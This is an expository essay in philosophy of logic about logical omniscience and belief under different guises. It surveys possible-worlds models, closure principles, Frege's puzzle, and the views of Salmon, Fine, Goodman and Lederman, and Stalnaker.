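# Logical non-omniscience: modelling agents who miss what follows from their beliefs or meet one proposition under two descriptions

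## Why do standard models make every agent logically omniscient?

Logical omniscience is the property of believing or knowing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one believes or knows. No human being has it. People who know the rules of chess overlook checkmates two moves away, and people who know what a prime number is may be unable to say whether 8,633 is one. The standard formal models of knowledge, belief and probability nevertheless give this property to every agent. They also rule out accepting a proposition under one description while doubting it under another. Philosophers, logicians, economists and computer scientists all rely on these models, and since the 1960s they have argued about how much of the standard picture one must give up to describe reasoners who lack this property.

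The standard models go back to the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), it remains the foundational text of epistemic logic, the study of how "knows" and "believes" behave in reasoning. Hintikka explained both words in terms of which possibilities an agent's information excludes.

### Belief as a set of possible worlds

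A possible world is a complete way things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with Zoe, who cannot see her yard and wonders whether it contains a hen and whether it contains a dog. Ignoring everything else, there are four worlds: hen and dog, hen only, dog only, and neither. The hen clucks all the time, the dog never barks, and Zoe has sharp ears, so what she hears rules out only the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so Zoe knows that there is a hen. Only one of them contains a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog. In general, an agent knows that P if and only if P is true in every world compatible with the agent's information. Belief is defined the same way, except that the worlds an agent has not ruled out may not include the actual one, since beliefs can be false.

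We can then treat a proposition, the content of a sentence, as the set of worlds in which the sentence is true. Robert Stalnaker, the philosopher most closely associated with this view, defined belief accordingly in *Inquiry* (1984). *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes his definition, on which to believe P is to be in a belief state that contains no possible world in which P is false. If B is the set of worlds the agent has not ruled out, the agent believes P exactly when B is a subset of P (B ⊆ P).

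Many people would rather repair the definition than drop it because it has advantages. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal mention two in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*. Someone who comes to believe that her keys are on the table will usually believe at once that they are not in her pocket, and in the model this is a single change, the removal of some worlds from B. A driver who swerves to avoid a moose surely believes that the moose is larger than a golf ball, although he has never thought of that sentence. Both results are harder to get from a theory that identifies beliefs with sentences stored in the head.

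### The closure principles

Kipper and colleagues also illustrate the problem with an example. Chip believes that the CVV of his debit card, its three-digit security code, is 107. The number 107 is prime, specifically the 28th prime, in every possible world.

The simplest is closure under entailment, which means that an agent who believes P believes whatever P entails. P entails Q when Q is true in every world where P is true, that is, when P ⊆ Q. If B ⊆ P and P ⊆ Q, then B ⊆ Q. Chip therefore believes that his code is prime.

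Closure under equivalence is the principle that an agent who believes P also believes anything that is true in exactly the same worlds as P. "The code is 107" and "the code is the 28th prime" are true in the same worlds, so on this view they express one proposition. If Chip believes that his code is 107, he also believes that it is the 28th prime, even if he has never counted primes.

Finally, a necessary truth is true in all worlds, so it is true in every world in anyone's belief state. On this model, then, Chip believes that 107 is prime, and so does everyone else who has a belief state. *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions* (Speaks 2007) adds that a necessary falsehood is true in no world and so entails everything, which means that anyone who believed one would believe every proposition. Since nobody believes every proposition, it follows on this model that nobody has ever held a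 false mathematical belief.

These derivations assume only that B is a set of worlds and that logic and arithmetic hold in each, so they apply however good or bad Chip is at arithmetic. There is no world in which his code is 107 and not prime, so a modeller cannot add one to the worlds open for him to represent that he has not worked out that 107 is prime. (Some logicians add impossible worlds for this purpose.) It also doesn't help to change which worlds are open from which others, as logicians do when they argue over whether a person who knows something must also know that she knows it. Axiom K, on which anyone who knows P and knows that P implies Q also knows Q, holds in every model of Hintikka's type regardless of those changes.

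The result seems wrong, because Chip does not seem to believe that his code is the 28th prime. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, urges some care here because terms such as "credence" belong to a theory, and nobody observes a credence directly. We can observe Chip saying "I don't know whether it's prime", or hesitating when money depends on the answer. Some remarks like this may reveal only ignorance of words, as when a person in a T-shirt says she does not know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit because she has forgotten how the scale works. Ignorance of words could explain part of the evidence, but a theory of belief ought to make sense of Chip's hesitation over a bet as well.

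### The same result for degrees of belief

One might hope to escape by dropping all-or-nothing belief for credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The hope fails. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, sets out the usual requirement on credences, Probabilism, in three clauses: a logical truth gets credence 1, a logical falsehood gets credence 0, and

c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) − c(A and B).

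The first clause is already omniscience about logical truths. The rest takes two lines. "B or not-B" is a logical truth and "B and not-B" a logical falsehood, so c(not-B) = 1 − c(B). Now suppose that A entails B. Then "A and not-B" is a falsehood, and the credence in "A or not-B" comes to c(A) + 1 − c(B). No credence exceeds 1, and so c(A) ≤ c(B). Where A and B entail each other, the inequality runs both ways and the two credences must be equal. If Chip is 90 per cent sure that his code is 107, he must be at least 90 per cent sure that it is prime and exactly 90 per cent sure that it is the 28th prime. (Strictly, this assumes that credences attach to sets of worlds. If they attach to sentences, and only the laws of propositional logic count, arithmetic may escape the requirement, though complicated tautologies will not.)

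Bayesians take Probabilism as the core of rational belief, and their oldest argument for it concerns bets. It assumes that a person with credence p in a claim should pay any price below p dollars for a ticket worth one dollar if the claim is true. Chip, for example, might have credence 0.9 that his code is 107 and credence 0.4 that it is not prime. He then pays 89 cents for a ticket on "107" and 39 cents for a ticket on "not prime", or $1.28 in total. Because 107 is prime, the two tickets don't both pay in any possible world, so he loses at least 28 cents whatever his code is. A more recent argument uses accuracy instead of money. For any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that are closer to the truth in every possible world.

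These arguments depend on which worlds they count as possible. The loss is certain for someone who knows that 107 is prime, but Chip has not ruled out that both tickets will pay. Pettigrew, following the philosopher Ian Hacking, identifies this choice of worlds as the hidden assumption. Pettigrew's example is a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and meets Peirce's Law, (((p → q) → p) → p). The formula is a tautology, so Probabilism requires certainty from the start. Yet nobody would call the student irrational for being unsure at first and growing surer as each of the four rows comes out true.

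### From two guises to a deduction

If propositions are sets of worlds, closure under equivalence leads to closure under entailment with only one further assumption. Closure under entailment seems much more demanding, because it requires agents to draw inferences, whereas closure under equivalence requires only that they not treat one proposition as two. The argument from equivalence to entailment derives from the philosopher Scott Soames. Speaks gives it in a few lines, and Stern, in *Doxastic Semantics and Ways of Believing*, rebuilds Soames's original version in set notation. Applied to Chip, it runs as follows.

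1. Chip believes that the code is 107. Call this proposition P.
2. In every world where the code is 107, the code is prime. Call the proposition that it is prime Q. Then P ⊆ Q, and so P is the same set as the overlap of P and Q.
3. That overlap is the proposition expressed by "the code is 107 and the code is prime". So this conjunction is something Chip already believes.
4. Whoever believes a conjunction believes each part of it. So Chip believes that the code is prime.

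Step 4 is the further assumption, which logicians call distribution over conjunction. Conversely, closure under entailment implies both closure under equivalence, since equivalent propositions entail each other, and distribution, since a conjunction entails its parts. So closure under entailment, which looks more demanding than closure under equivalence, adds only distribution to it.

If propositions are sets of worlds, someone who fails to make a deduction can have gone wrong in only two ways. Suppose Chip accepts that the code is 107 but does not accept that it is prime. He may believe the proposition under the description "the code is 107" and fail to recognise it when it recurs as "the code is 107 and prime". Or he may accept the conjunction as a conjunction but not accept its second half. The second description fits Chip badly, because if someone asks him whether the code is 107 and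 prime, he will hesitate over the whole question for the same reason that he hesitates over "is it prime?". His trouble then resembles that of the person in Frege's puzzle who does not realise that Hesperus and Phosphorus are one planet, even though no names are involved and Chip lacks only arithmetic.

The reduction shows where the failure occurs but doesn't make it easier to avoid. To see that the two sentences pick out the same worlds, Chip has to check that none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides 107, which is the same work the deduction would have required. The argument also depends on step 3, which treats conjunction as the overlap of two sets. Stern points out that this step fails in exact truthmaker semantics, a theory in which whatever makes a sentence true must be wholly relevant to it. A theorist who accepts this semantics can refuse to identify "107" with "107 and prime", but has to give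 up sets of worlds as the contents of belief.

### Three different failures

Discussions of omniscience often fail to distinguish lapses that call for different treatment. Chip misses an equivalence if he believes that his code is 107 but not that it is the 28th prime. He misses a consequence if he believes that his code is 107 but not the weaker claim that it is prime. A person may also hold two beliefs and never combine them. Suppose Chip knows his code and has read in a letter from his bank that all cards with the code 107 need replacing. He remembers the letter only when he thinks about his bank and the code only when he shops, so he does nothing about the card.

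Stalnaker describes a simple machine that shows this last failure in isolation, and *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* repeats the example. The machine receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together, their outputs determine whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing the machine does can depend on the sum until an engineer adds a third component that takes both outputs.

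*Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago 2006) lists seven closure conditions known as omniscience and ranks closure under entailment as the strongest, because it implies all the others. That is correct if several beliefs can serve as premises together. If the principle covers only one premise at a time, an agent can satisfy it and believe both P and that P implies Q without believing Q, because the agent need not believe the conjunction of the two premises. In the possible-worlds model, an agent who believes two claims always believes their conjunction, because if every world compatible with the agent's beliefs is in P and in Q, every such world is in their overlap. This doesn't hold for credences. Credence 0.9 in each of two claims guarantees only 0.8 in their conjunction, so a person who believes whatever reaches 0.9 may be right to believe both claims and not the conjunction.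 The same argument can't justify believing only one of two equivalent claims.

### The defence by idealisation

Hintikka saw the problem in 1962 but kept the rules. On his early view, the logic describes what an agent can defend. If Chip says he knows the code is 107 but denies knowing that it is prime, somebody could take him through an argument he would accept, after which it would be irrational for him to keep denying it. Jago objects that what people can be persuaded of doesn't match what the logic says they know. Almost anyone immediately accepts that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, yet Hintikka's logic does not count this among the things everyone knows. The logic also counts some things that an agent could not be persuaded of, because the sentence is too long for any person to parse, or because the agent is an intuitionist, a logician who rejects some classical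 steps of proof. One can mend the definition by replacing "an argument the agent would accept" with "a proof", but then the defence amounts to saying that agents should know what follows from their knowledge because it follows. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm had already objected to this circularity.

A better version holds that the model describes implicit belief, the information an agent carries whether or not the agent can access it. Schwarz gives an example that lends this some support, in which he explains to a ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. At no step could she have said "I didn't know that"; the explanation only arranged information she already had. On another reading, the model describes an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and memory, who sets the standard for the rest of us. Pettigrew thinks ordinary people may rationally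 be ignorant of logical truths, but still accepts omniscience as a requirement on agents without computational limits.

Stalnaker thinks such a defence falls short, though he has more reason than most to want it to succeed. An idealisation is harmless when it leaves out something peripheral to the subject, as friction often is to the path of a planet. But this one leaves out reasoning, which is central to a theory of reasoners. In the first of two papers on the problem, published in 1991, Stalnaker objects that we can't make sense of a deductively omniscient agent processing information or computing anything. Such an agent has nothing to work out. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, gives an example from arithmetic. If agents are omniscient, whoever knows the Peano axioms, the usual basis for the theory of whole numbers, already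 knows every theorem, and it becomes a mystery how anyone learns anything from a proof.

The appeal to implicit belief faces a further difficulty on Stalnaker's account, where to believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Suppose someone offers Chip a hundred dollars to say within two seconds whether his code is prime. He wants the money and, according to the model, believes that the code is prime, so he should say yes. Instead, he says nothing or guesses. If he believes it implicitly, the belief makes no difference to what he does even when he needs it, so it is hard to see how it fits Stalnaker's definition.

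## How can someone believe and not believe the same proposition?

In McCarthy's (1979) *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, Pat knows Mike's telephone number, which happens to be the same as Mary's. If Pat dials Mike's number, Pat also dials Mary's, but it doesn't follow that Pat knows Mary's number. If a program for placing calls replaced "Mike's number" with "Mary's number" everywhere, it would wrongly conclude that Pat is the person to ask for Mary's number.

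This case is easy to model with possible worlds. "Mike's number" and "Mary's number" are descriptions that can pick out different things in different worlds. In every world that Pat has not ruled out, Mike's number is 333-3333. In some of those worlds Mary has the same number, and in others she has a different one. So Pat knows what Mike's number is but not what Mary's is. If Pat learns that the two share a number, Pat can rule out the worlds in which the numbers differ, and then knows both. A program can also use possible worlds to prove that someone does not know that a sentence is true. McCarthy reports that Christopher Goad had shown how to do this by proving that there are possible worlds in which the sentence is false.

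### When the identity is necessary

The method fails for proper names. In the standard example, used throughout the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem*, Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but doesn't realise that he is her colleague Clark Kent. We would naturally say that she doesn't believe that Clark can fly. To treat her like Pat, we would need a world in which Superman and Clark are two people. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that there is no such world, because a name, unlike most descriptions, stands for the same thing in every possible world. When we say that Jupiter might never have formed, we are talking about that very planet. Likewise, there are worlds in which Superman never becomes a reporter, but none in which he is somebody other than Clark. "Superman flies" and "Clark flies" are therefore true in exactly the same worlds. If propositions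 are sets of worlds, Lois seems both to believe and not to believe one proposition.

The puzzle doesn't depend on having two names, since Kripke also has a case with only one. Peter has heard of a pianist called Paderewski and a politician called Paderewski, and doesn't realise that they are the same man. It is natural to say that Peter knows that Paderewski (the pianist) has a gift for music, but not that Paderewski (the politician) has one. *Perspectivism* (Goodman and Lederman 2020) adapts a similar case from Stephen Schiffer in which the reports don't include clarifying brackets. Shorty steals Thelma's purse in New York, and she sees him limp away but doesn't get a good look at him. The next day the police put him in a line-up. He arrives early so that she won't see him walk, and she can't pick him out. A friend of Shorty's tells the story in a bar: she knew Shorty limped, so he got there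 early, and since she didn't see him walk in, she didn't know Shorty limped. Everybody understands the friend, even though he uses the same words to affirm and then deny that she knew Shorty limped.

Stalnaker, who wants to keep sets of worlds as the contents of belief, replies that people like Lois don't know what some words stand for. Other philosophers have changed the account of propositions, of belief, or of the word "believes".

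### Senses, guises and contexts

The German logician Gottlob Frege raised the puzzle in 1892 and answered it by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. "Superman" and "Clark" have the same reference, the man himself, but different senses, which are ways of thinking of the reference. Frege held that words after "believes that" refer to their senses instead of their usual references. "Lois believes that Superman flies" and "Lois believes that Clark flies" therefore relate Lois to different thoughts, and she can believe the first without believing the second. On this view, nobody in the examples both believes and disbelieves the same thing.

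McCarthy took the idea from Frege and put it into a formal language, with one term for Mike's number and another for the concept of Mike's number. What Pat knows depends on the concept. This method also handles cases that possible worlds cannot. The concepts *Cicero* and *Tully* both denote the Roman orator, but a program can record that Philip knows that Cicero denounced Catiline and does not know that Tully did. McCarthy leaves open what a concept is.

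There are reasons to doubt Frege's theory. Suppose the sense of "Aristotle" is something like "the pupil of Plato who taught Alexander". Then it would be a necessary truth that Aristotle taught Alexander if both existed, and we could know it without historical evidence. But Aristotle might have died as a boy, and we do need historical evidence to know that he taught Alexander. If senses are not descriptions, a Fregean has to say what else they are. Donald Davidson also found it incredible that words should change their reference after "believes". In "Galileo believed that the Earth moves, and it does", the word "it" plainly refers to the Earth, and seems to get that reference from "the Earth", which on Frege's theory refers to a sense. In "Lex suspects that Lois believes that Clark flies", "Clark" apparently has to refer to a sense of a sense, and so on without limit as more such verbs are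 added.

Neo-Russellians do without senses. They hold that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence says, a doctrine called Millianism, so "Superman flies" and "Clark flies" express one proposition. That proposition can be presented to a believer in different ways, called guises. Salmon (2012), in *Recurrence*, analyses belief as a relation between a person, a proposition and a guise. A person believes a proposition if they grasp and accept it under some guise. A rational person who mistakes one proposition for two, or merely doubts whether it is one, must be grasping it under two guises. Lois accepts the proposition under its "Superman" guise and rejects it under its "Clark" guise. Since accepting it under one guise is enough for belief, she believes that Clark flies, and it is false to say that she doesn't.

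On this view, nobody can believe and not believe the same proposition. People can, however, believe a proposition while failing to accept it under some guise, and they can also believe its negation. Kripke's Pierre grew up in France and accepts "Londres est jolie". He now lives in London and also accepts "London is not pretty", because he doesn't know that Londres is London. Salmon concludes that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. A drawback of the view is that it implies ordinary speakers say something false almost every time they describe a confusion of this kind. Goodman and Lederman add that it makes it hard to explain how speakers tell each other about Lois's state of mind without mentioning guises.

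Goodman and Lederman's own view is contextualist. They agree with Salmon that there is one proposition, but hold that "knows" can ascribe different things at different points in a sentence. They compare "knows" to "now". "Nour is sitting now, and Nour is not sitting now" is true if somebody says it while Nour is getting up, because the second "now" refers to a later time. Similarly, "Lois knows that Superman flies, but she doesn't know that Clark flies" can be true because the context shifts in the middle. Fregeans need such shifts too, since the friend in the bar uses "Shorty" twice and, on Frege's theory, the name must have had a different sense each time.

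### Does repeating a name change what is said?

Lois doesn't notice that the same man comes up twice in her thinking. Some philosophers hold that a sentence can mark such a recurrence. In 1954 Hilary Putnam proposed that "Unmarried men socialize with other unmarried men" differs in meaning from "Unmarried men socialize with other bachelors", even if "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are exact synonyms, because the first sentence repeats a term. David Kaplan later took up the idea, and Kit Fine built a theory on it in *Semantic Relationism* (2007). According to Fine, the two occurrences of the name in "Cicero admires Cicero" are coordinated, which means that together they represent the man as the same, while the two names in "Cicero admires Tully" normally are not. Fine denies that coordination is an extra piece of information, such as that Cicero is identical to Cicero.

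Fine's main argument against Salmon concerns a very easy deduction. Pierre accepts "Londres est jolie" and "London is a capital", but is in no position to conclude that London is a pretty capital. A bilingual speaker such as Jacques Cousteau accepts the same two sentences and draws the conclusion at once. If a name contributes only its bearer to a proposition, as Millians hold, Pierre and Cousteau start from the same two premises. Fine says that Millians must therefore suppose that Cousteau has some further information, and argues that this information would have to be absurdly strong.

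1. Suppose that I works as a third premise, and that with its help the deduction is valid even for somebody who has not noticed that London occurs in both of the other premises.
2. Then I should still work if we add some detail to each premise. Add "and stands on a river" to "London is pretty" and "and does not stand on a river" to "London is a capital". Together with I, these yield a contradiction.
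3. By supposition, the contradiction does not depend on London's occurring twice. So I also contradicts the pair "something pretty stands on a river" and "some capital does not stand on a river".
4. It follows from I that if one pretty capital stands on a river, they all do. Since the same argument works for any other quality, all pretty capitals are exactly alike.

That is false, so Cousteau can't know it. Salmon rejects the supposition in step 1. Cousteau has no third premise, but he recognises London when it comes up under another name. The obvious third premise would be "London is Londres". For a Millian, that expresses the proposition that London is London, which Pierre already believes. He lacks a way of taking it in as "this city is that city". *Against Semantic Relationism* (Salmón 2018), a collection by the same philosopher under a different spelling of his name, includes a reply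 in which Fine defends the proof as valid and denies that Salmon has a counterexample. By then they disagree less about the logic than about who is committed to step 1. If Salmon is right that no Millian needs it, the proof doesn't refute his view. It still gives a good reason not to treat recognition as an extra belief among the agent's premises.

Salmon also denies that coordination belongs to the meaning of sentences. Fine's evidence is that if you say "Cicero is an orator" and later "Cicero was honest", anyone who asks whether you meant the same man has misunderstood you. Salmon replies that such a hearer is unsure which of two names spelled "Cicero" you used, just as someone might be unsure which kind of bank Jones went to. Pierre, by contrast, understands both of his sentences and knows which city each is about, but still doesn't connect them. Similarly, someone could learn "ketchup"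 and "catsup" from two different bottles and never find out that both words name the same sauce. Peter's case is harder for Fine, because the same name recurs and Peter still takes it to stand for two men. Fine says that Peter has two "individual uses" of "Paderewski", which seems right but makes coordination depend on Peter as well as on the words.

Pierre and Chip both fail to recognise a proposition when they meet it again. Kripke says that Pierre lacks information, not logical ability, since no amount of thought would tell him that Londres is London. Chip has not worked out that his code is prime, but he could do so by arithmetic alone.

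### Boxes and perspectives

Goodman and Lederman work out their view in a deliberately simple model. People think in a mental language whose sentences have meanings, and each person has a "box" of sentences for each attitude verb, such as "know" or "believe". The boxes need not correspond to places in the brain. Let S be Lois's mental sentence for "Superman flies" and C her mental sentence for "Clark flies". Both express the same proposition. S is in her "know" box but C is not, and "not C" is in her "believe" box.

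A perspective is a set of mental sentences, and the conversational context determines which perspective applies to each use of an attitude verb. "Lois knows that P" is true if and only if the perspective contains a sentence that means P and is in Lois's "know" box. When somebody says that Lois knows that Superman flies, the perspective contains S, her mental sentence "Superman flies", so the report is true. When the speaker adds that she doesn't know that Clark flies, the perspective has changed to one that contains C, "Clark flies", but not S. C isn't in her "know" box, so this report is also true.

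The obvious worry is that such a flexible word can't obey any laws. Mark Crimmins and John Perry, the best-known defenders of the approach, concluded that belief sentences have no simple logic. Goodman and Lederman think this is too pessimistic. They call a principle good if all its instances are true whenever we hold the context fixed. "Whoever knows that P believes that P" is good if every sentence in a person's "know" box is also in that person's "believe" box, because whatever sentence makes the first half true makes the second half true too. Principles that contain a "not" are less safe. Suppose that Lois is sure of S and unsure of C. In a perspective that contains both, she is sure that Superman flies and also unsure whether he does. To rule out such results, one has to restrict perspectives, and Goodman and Lederman consider these conditions:

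- Injectivity: no two sentences in a perspective mean the same proposition.
- Closure: a perspective contains the negations of its sentences and every conjunction, disjunction and conditional that one can build from them. (This concerns which sentences count in a conversation. Closure under entailment concerns what people believe.)
- Transparency: if two sentences in a perspective mean the same proposition, and a person has one of them in some box and grasps the other, then the other is in that box too. To grasp a sentence is to have it in at least one box.
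- Decomposition: if a perspective contains a sentence, it contains the shorter sentences that are parts of it.

Injectivity stops Lois from being sure and unsure at once. Closure ensures that whoever believes P and believes Q also believes "P and Q", provided that people's boxes follow the same pattern. But together they imply that no proposition is identical to its double negation, because a closed perspective that contains a sentence also contains "not not" that sentence, and injectivity requires the two to differ in meaning. This is impossible if propositions are sets of worlds. McCarthy had already noticed the choice, and doubted that ordinary usage or usefulness in AI would settle whether "not not Q" should be the same concept as Q. Goodman and Lederman's weaker substitute for injectivity, transparency, lets a perspective contain two sentences for one proposition as long as the person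 under discussion treats them alike.

### Two impossibility proofs

Even the milder condition causes problems. Both proofs rely on the assumption, which Goodman and Lederman call articulation, that every mental sentence anybody grasps is in some perspective. They also start from the fact that Lois believes that Superman flies and Clark doesn't. D stands for this mental sentence, "S and not C".

Their Proposition 9 states that articulation, decomposition and transparency are not all true.

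1. D is in Lois's "believe" box, so by articulation some perspective contains D.
2. S and C are parts of D, so by decomposition the perspective contains both.
3. S and C mean the same proposition. S is in Lois's "know" box, and she grasps C.
4. By transparency, C is in her "know" box. But it isn't.

Proposition 10 replaces decomposition with closure and adds coarseness, the principle that "P and not P" is the same proposition as "(P and not P) and not (P and not P)". It states that articulation, coarseness, transparency and closure are not all true.

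1. As before, some perspective contains D.
2. By closure it also contains "not D", and therefore "D and not D".
3. Since S and C both mean P, D means "P and not P", and "D and not D" means "(P and not P) and not (P and not P)". By coarseness these are one proposition.
4. D is in Lois's "believe" box. We may suppose that she grasps "D and not D". By transparency, "D and not D" is in her "believe" box as well.
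5. But "D and not D" contradicts itself openly, and Lois, who is confused only about a man, does not believe it.

Goodman and Lederman keep articulation, because without it the boxes would have too little to do with what we ordinarily call belief. Anyone who takes propositions to be sets of worlds must also keep coarseness, since neither contradiction in Proposition 10 is true in any world. Such a theorist must therefore give up either transparency or closure.

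### What this costs a coarse-grained theory

The model seems at first to offer the coarse-grained theorist a way out of logical omniscience. Soames's argument from equivalence to entailment relied on the principle that whoever believes that P and Q believes that P and believes that Q, and this principle fails in the model. Goodman and Lederman's example is Ramy, who believes that Jahangir drinks milk and Jansher drinks water. Suppose that the perspective contains only the mental sentence for the whole conjunction and what can be built from it with "not", "and", "or" and "if". No sentence in the perspective means just that Jahangir drinks milk, so "Ramy believes that Jahangir drinks milk" is false in that context, whatever is in his boxes. Goodman and Lederman accept this and replace the principle with a weaker one that applies to people who understand the questions whether P and whether Q.

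Chip understands the question whether his code is prime, so the weaker principle applies to him. The way out fails in any case if perspectives are closed. A closed perspective that contains Chip's mental sentences for "the code is 107" and "the code is prime" also contains "the code is 107 or the code is prime". Chip accepts this disjunction because he accepts its first half, so it is in his "believe" box. The code is prime in every world where it is 107, so the disjunction is true in exactly the worlds where the code is prime. If propositions are sets of worlds, the disjunction therefore means that the code is prime, and Chip believes that his code is prime. The same argument works for anything else that follows from what he believes, as long as the perspective contains a sentence for it and he accepts the disjunction, so his beliefs are again almost closed under entailment.

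Goodman and Lederman make a similar point about mathematics with the sentence "In 1900, Frege didn't know that naïve set theory is inconsistent". If there is only one necessary truth, the inconsistency of naïve set theory is the same proposition as "if naïve set theory is inconsistent, then it is inconsistent", which Frege knew. A closed perspective that contains a sentence for the former contains one for the latter, so the report about Frege is false. A coarse-grained theorist who wants the report to be true has to give up closure for perspectives, and then can't use closure to guarantee that someone who believes P and believes Q counts as believing "P and Q". Goodman and Lederman regard that as a serious drawback.

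They also consider keeping closure and transparency and making propositions finer. Propositions need not be as fine as sentences. "P" and "not not P" can still be the same proposition, as can "P and Q" and "Q and P", although "P" and "P and P" cannot. But by Proposition 9 decomposition must be given up, and another sentence is then a problem: "That Superman flies and that Clark doesn't fly are both things that Lois believes." It has only one attitude verb, so the context cannot shift within it. Its perspective must contain a sentence for each thing she believes, say S and "not C". By closure it also contains "not S", which means the same as "not C". Transparency then requires "not S" to be in her "believe" box. It isn't, so the sentence comes out false, though it seems plainly true.

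Goodman and Lederman prefer to give up transparency, because of how they think speakers and hearers settle on a perspective. On their view, someone who talks about Lois has in mind certain ways she thinks of a man, which correspond to names in her mental vocabulary. Only some of these names are relevant in a given conversation, and the perspective consists of all the sentences that can be built once the other names are excluded from the vocabulary. Such a perspective always satisfies decomposition, because the parts of a sentence use only vocabulary found in the whole. Transparency is then false by Proposition 9, and the principle that nobody believes both P and not P has to be given up too. That principle can be restored with a proviso such as "setting aside identity confusion", which limits it to contexts whose perspectives happen to be transparent.

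It also follows that "Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark", the sentence philosophers usually use to introduce the puzzle, is false. In an ordinary use of that sentence, both of her names for the man are relevant, so the perspective contains every sentence one can build from them, including "Superman is Superman". That sentence is in her "know" box and expresses the same proposition as "Superman is Clark", so Lois knows that Superman is Clark.

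Goodman and Lederman admit that this counts against their view, but reply that such sentences are rare outside philosophy, because we seldom have two names that match a person's two ways of thinking about something. Thelma's case is more typical. They also follow Jennifer Saul in distrusting what people say about pairs like "Superman" and "Clark", since people make odd judgements about them even when nobody's beliefs are in question. For example, "Clark is never around when Superman is" sounds true, although they are one man. Speakers can also say what Lois doesn't know by using descriptions instead of names, as with "Mike's number" and "Mary's number". It is still true that she doesn't know that the reporter at the next desk is the man in the cape.

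This defence is reasonable for names, but it is weaker for someone who adopts the view and also holds that propositions are sets of worlds. If the perspectives are closed, "Chip doesn't know that his code is prime" is false too, and mathematics teachers make reports of that kind routinely. Goodman and Lederman point out that neo-Russellians, at least, are badly placed to object to this. Soames objected to coarse-grained propositions because they make ordinary reports of mathematical ignorance false, but his own theory makes ordinary reports about Lois false.

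### The Fregean reply

A Fregean can accept the boxes without the perspectives. If senses are themselves mental representations, as Goodman and Lederman suggest for the sake of comparison, then "Lois knows that Clark flies" is true just when C is in her "know" box, and any principle that holds of the boxes also holds of the reports. Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark, and she can believe D without believing anything openly self-contradictory. Chip's case is no harder to explain, since "the code is 107" and "the code is 107 and prime" are different thoughts. But distinguishing the thoughts doesn't settle which of them a competent reasoner must accept together.

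Fregeans have to reject the rule that if Superman is Clark, replacing one name with the other in a sentence never changes whether it is true. Goodman and Lederman say their main reason for not being Fregeans is the difficulty of doing logic without this rule. The conflict that Fregeans avoid for names also returns in general claims, such as "There is nobody whom Lois believes to fly and also believes not to fly". In Kaplan's 1968 treatment, Lois believes of a man that he flies if she accepts "he flies" under some mental name for him. She accepts it under one name for Superman and accepts its negation under another, so Superman is a counterexample to the general claim.

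Lederman (2022) later takes up the Fregean side of this problem in *Fregeanism, sententialism, and scope*, starting from the sentence "There is a planet which Plato believed was bright". On a simple Fregean theory, what Plato believes is made of senses, and since no sense is a planet, nothing could make the sentence true. Lederman gives every expression two values, its ordinary reference and its sense, and computes both for longer expressions from the values of their parts. "Hesperus", for instance, has the planet Venus as one value and a way of thinking of Venus as the other. This is meant to let "which Plato believed was bright" express a property that planets can have, even though Plato's belief is a relation to senses.

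Some belief reports need more than this. Suppose Ann, Bill, Carol and Dan each win a different race. John thinks that two of the four lost, but has no opinion about which two. It seems true to say that John believes two winners lost, although he would never think "two winners lost" and doesn't believe of any particular winner that they lost. Lederman argues that a Fregean can account for this reading too, by adapting a method that linguists developed for possible worlds.

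## Is the missing knowledge only knowledge about words?

Stalnaker says that Lois doesn't know what some of her words stand for, and he explains mathematical ignorance in much the same way. On his view everyone believes the one necessary truth, but no string of symbols has to express it, because people might have used the symbols differently. So someone who seems not to know that 107 is prime lacks the contingent information that the sentence "107 is prime" expresses the necessary truth. This explanation, called the metalinguistic strategy, distinguishes mathematical beliefs without a finer-grained account of propositions. The worlds in which "107 is prime" expresses the necessary truth aren't the same as those in which "109 is prime" does, so learning that one sentence expresses it is different from learning that the other does.

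The strategy works well for Schwarz's example of the person in a T-shirt who says she doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Fifty degrees Fahrenheit is 10 degrees Celsius, and she is sure that it is warmer than that. So she already believes the proposition that "It is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit" expresses. But she hasn't ruled out worlds in which English speakers use "50 degrees Fahrenheit" for some much higher temperature, which a conversion table would allow her to do.

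Stalnaker can treat Chip in the same way. In every world compatible with Chip's beliefs the code is 107, but in some of them "the 28th prime" stands for another number, such as 103 if people there count 1 as a prime. Chip rules out these worlds by counting the primes, and so learns that "My code is the 28th prime" expresses something he already believed. But the woman has forgotten how a scale works, while Chip may already know what "prime" means, that 1 is not a prime, and how to count.

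Soysal (2024), in *The Metalinguistic Construal of Mathematical Propositions*, defends the strategy against objections that it gives a strange account of what mathematical propositions are, and against objections that it still implies that people know more mathematics than they do.

### Do mathematicians study sentences?

Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, raises an objection of the first kind, a variant of the logician Alonzo Church's objection about translation. If "Chip doesn't know that 107 is prime" means that Chip lacks knowledge about an English sentence, then a faithful German translation should mention that English sentence too, but the ordinary translation mentions no sentence. Chip and a pupil in Berlin also seem to learn the same thing when each works out that 107 is prime, though on the metalinguistic view one learns something about English and the other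 something about German. Nuffer argues that Stalnaker's attempt to avoid the problem fails.

The view seems less strange on a different picture of mathematics. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that axioms fix what mathematical words mean and that mathematicians find out which sentences follow from the axioms. On this picture, Chip understands "prime" because he knows the definition, but he is still ignorant about language in the sense that he can't tell whether a given sentence follows from it.

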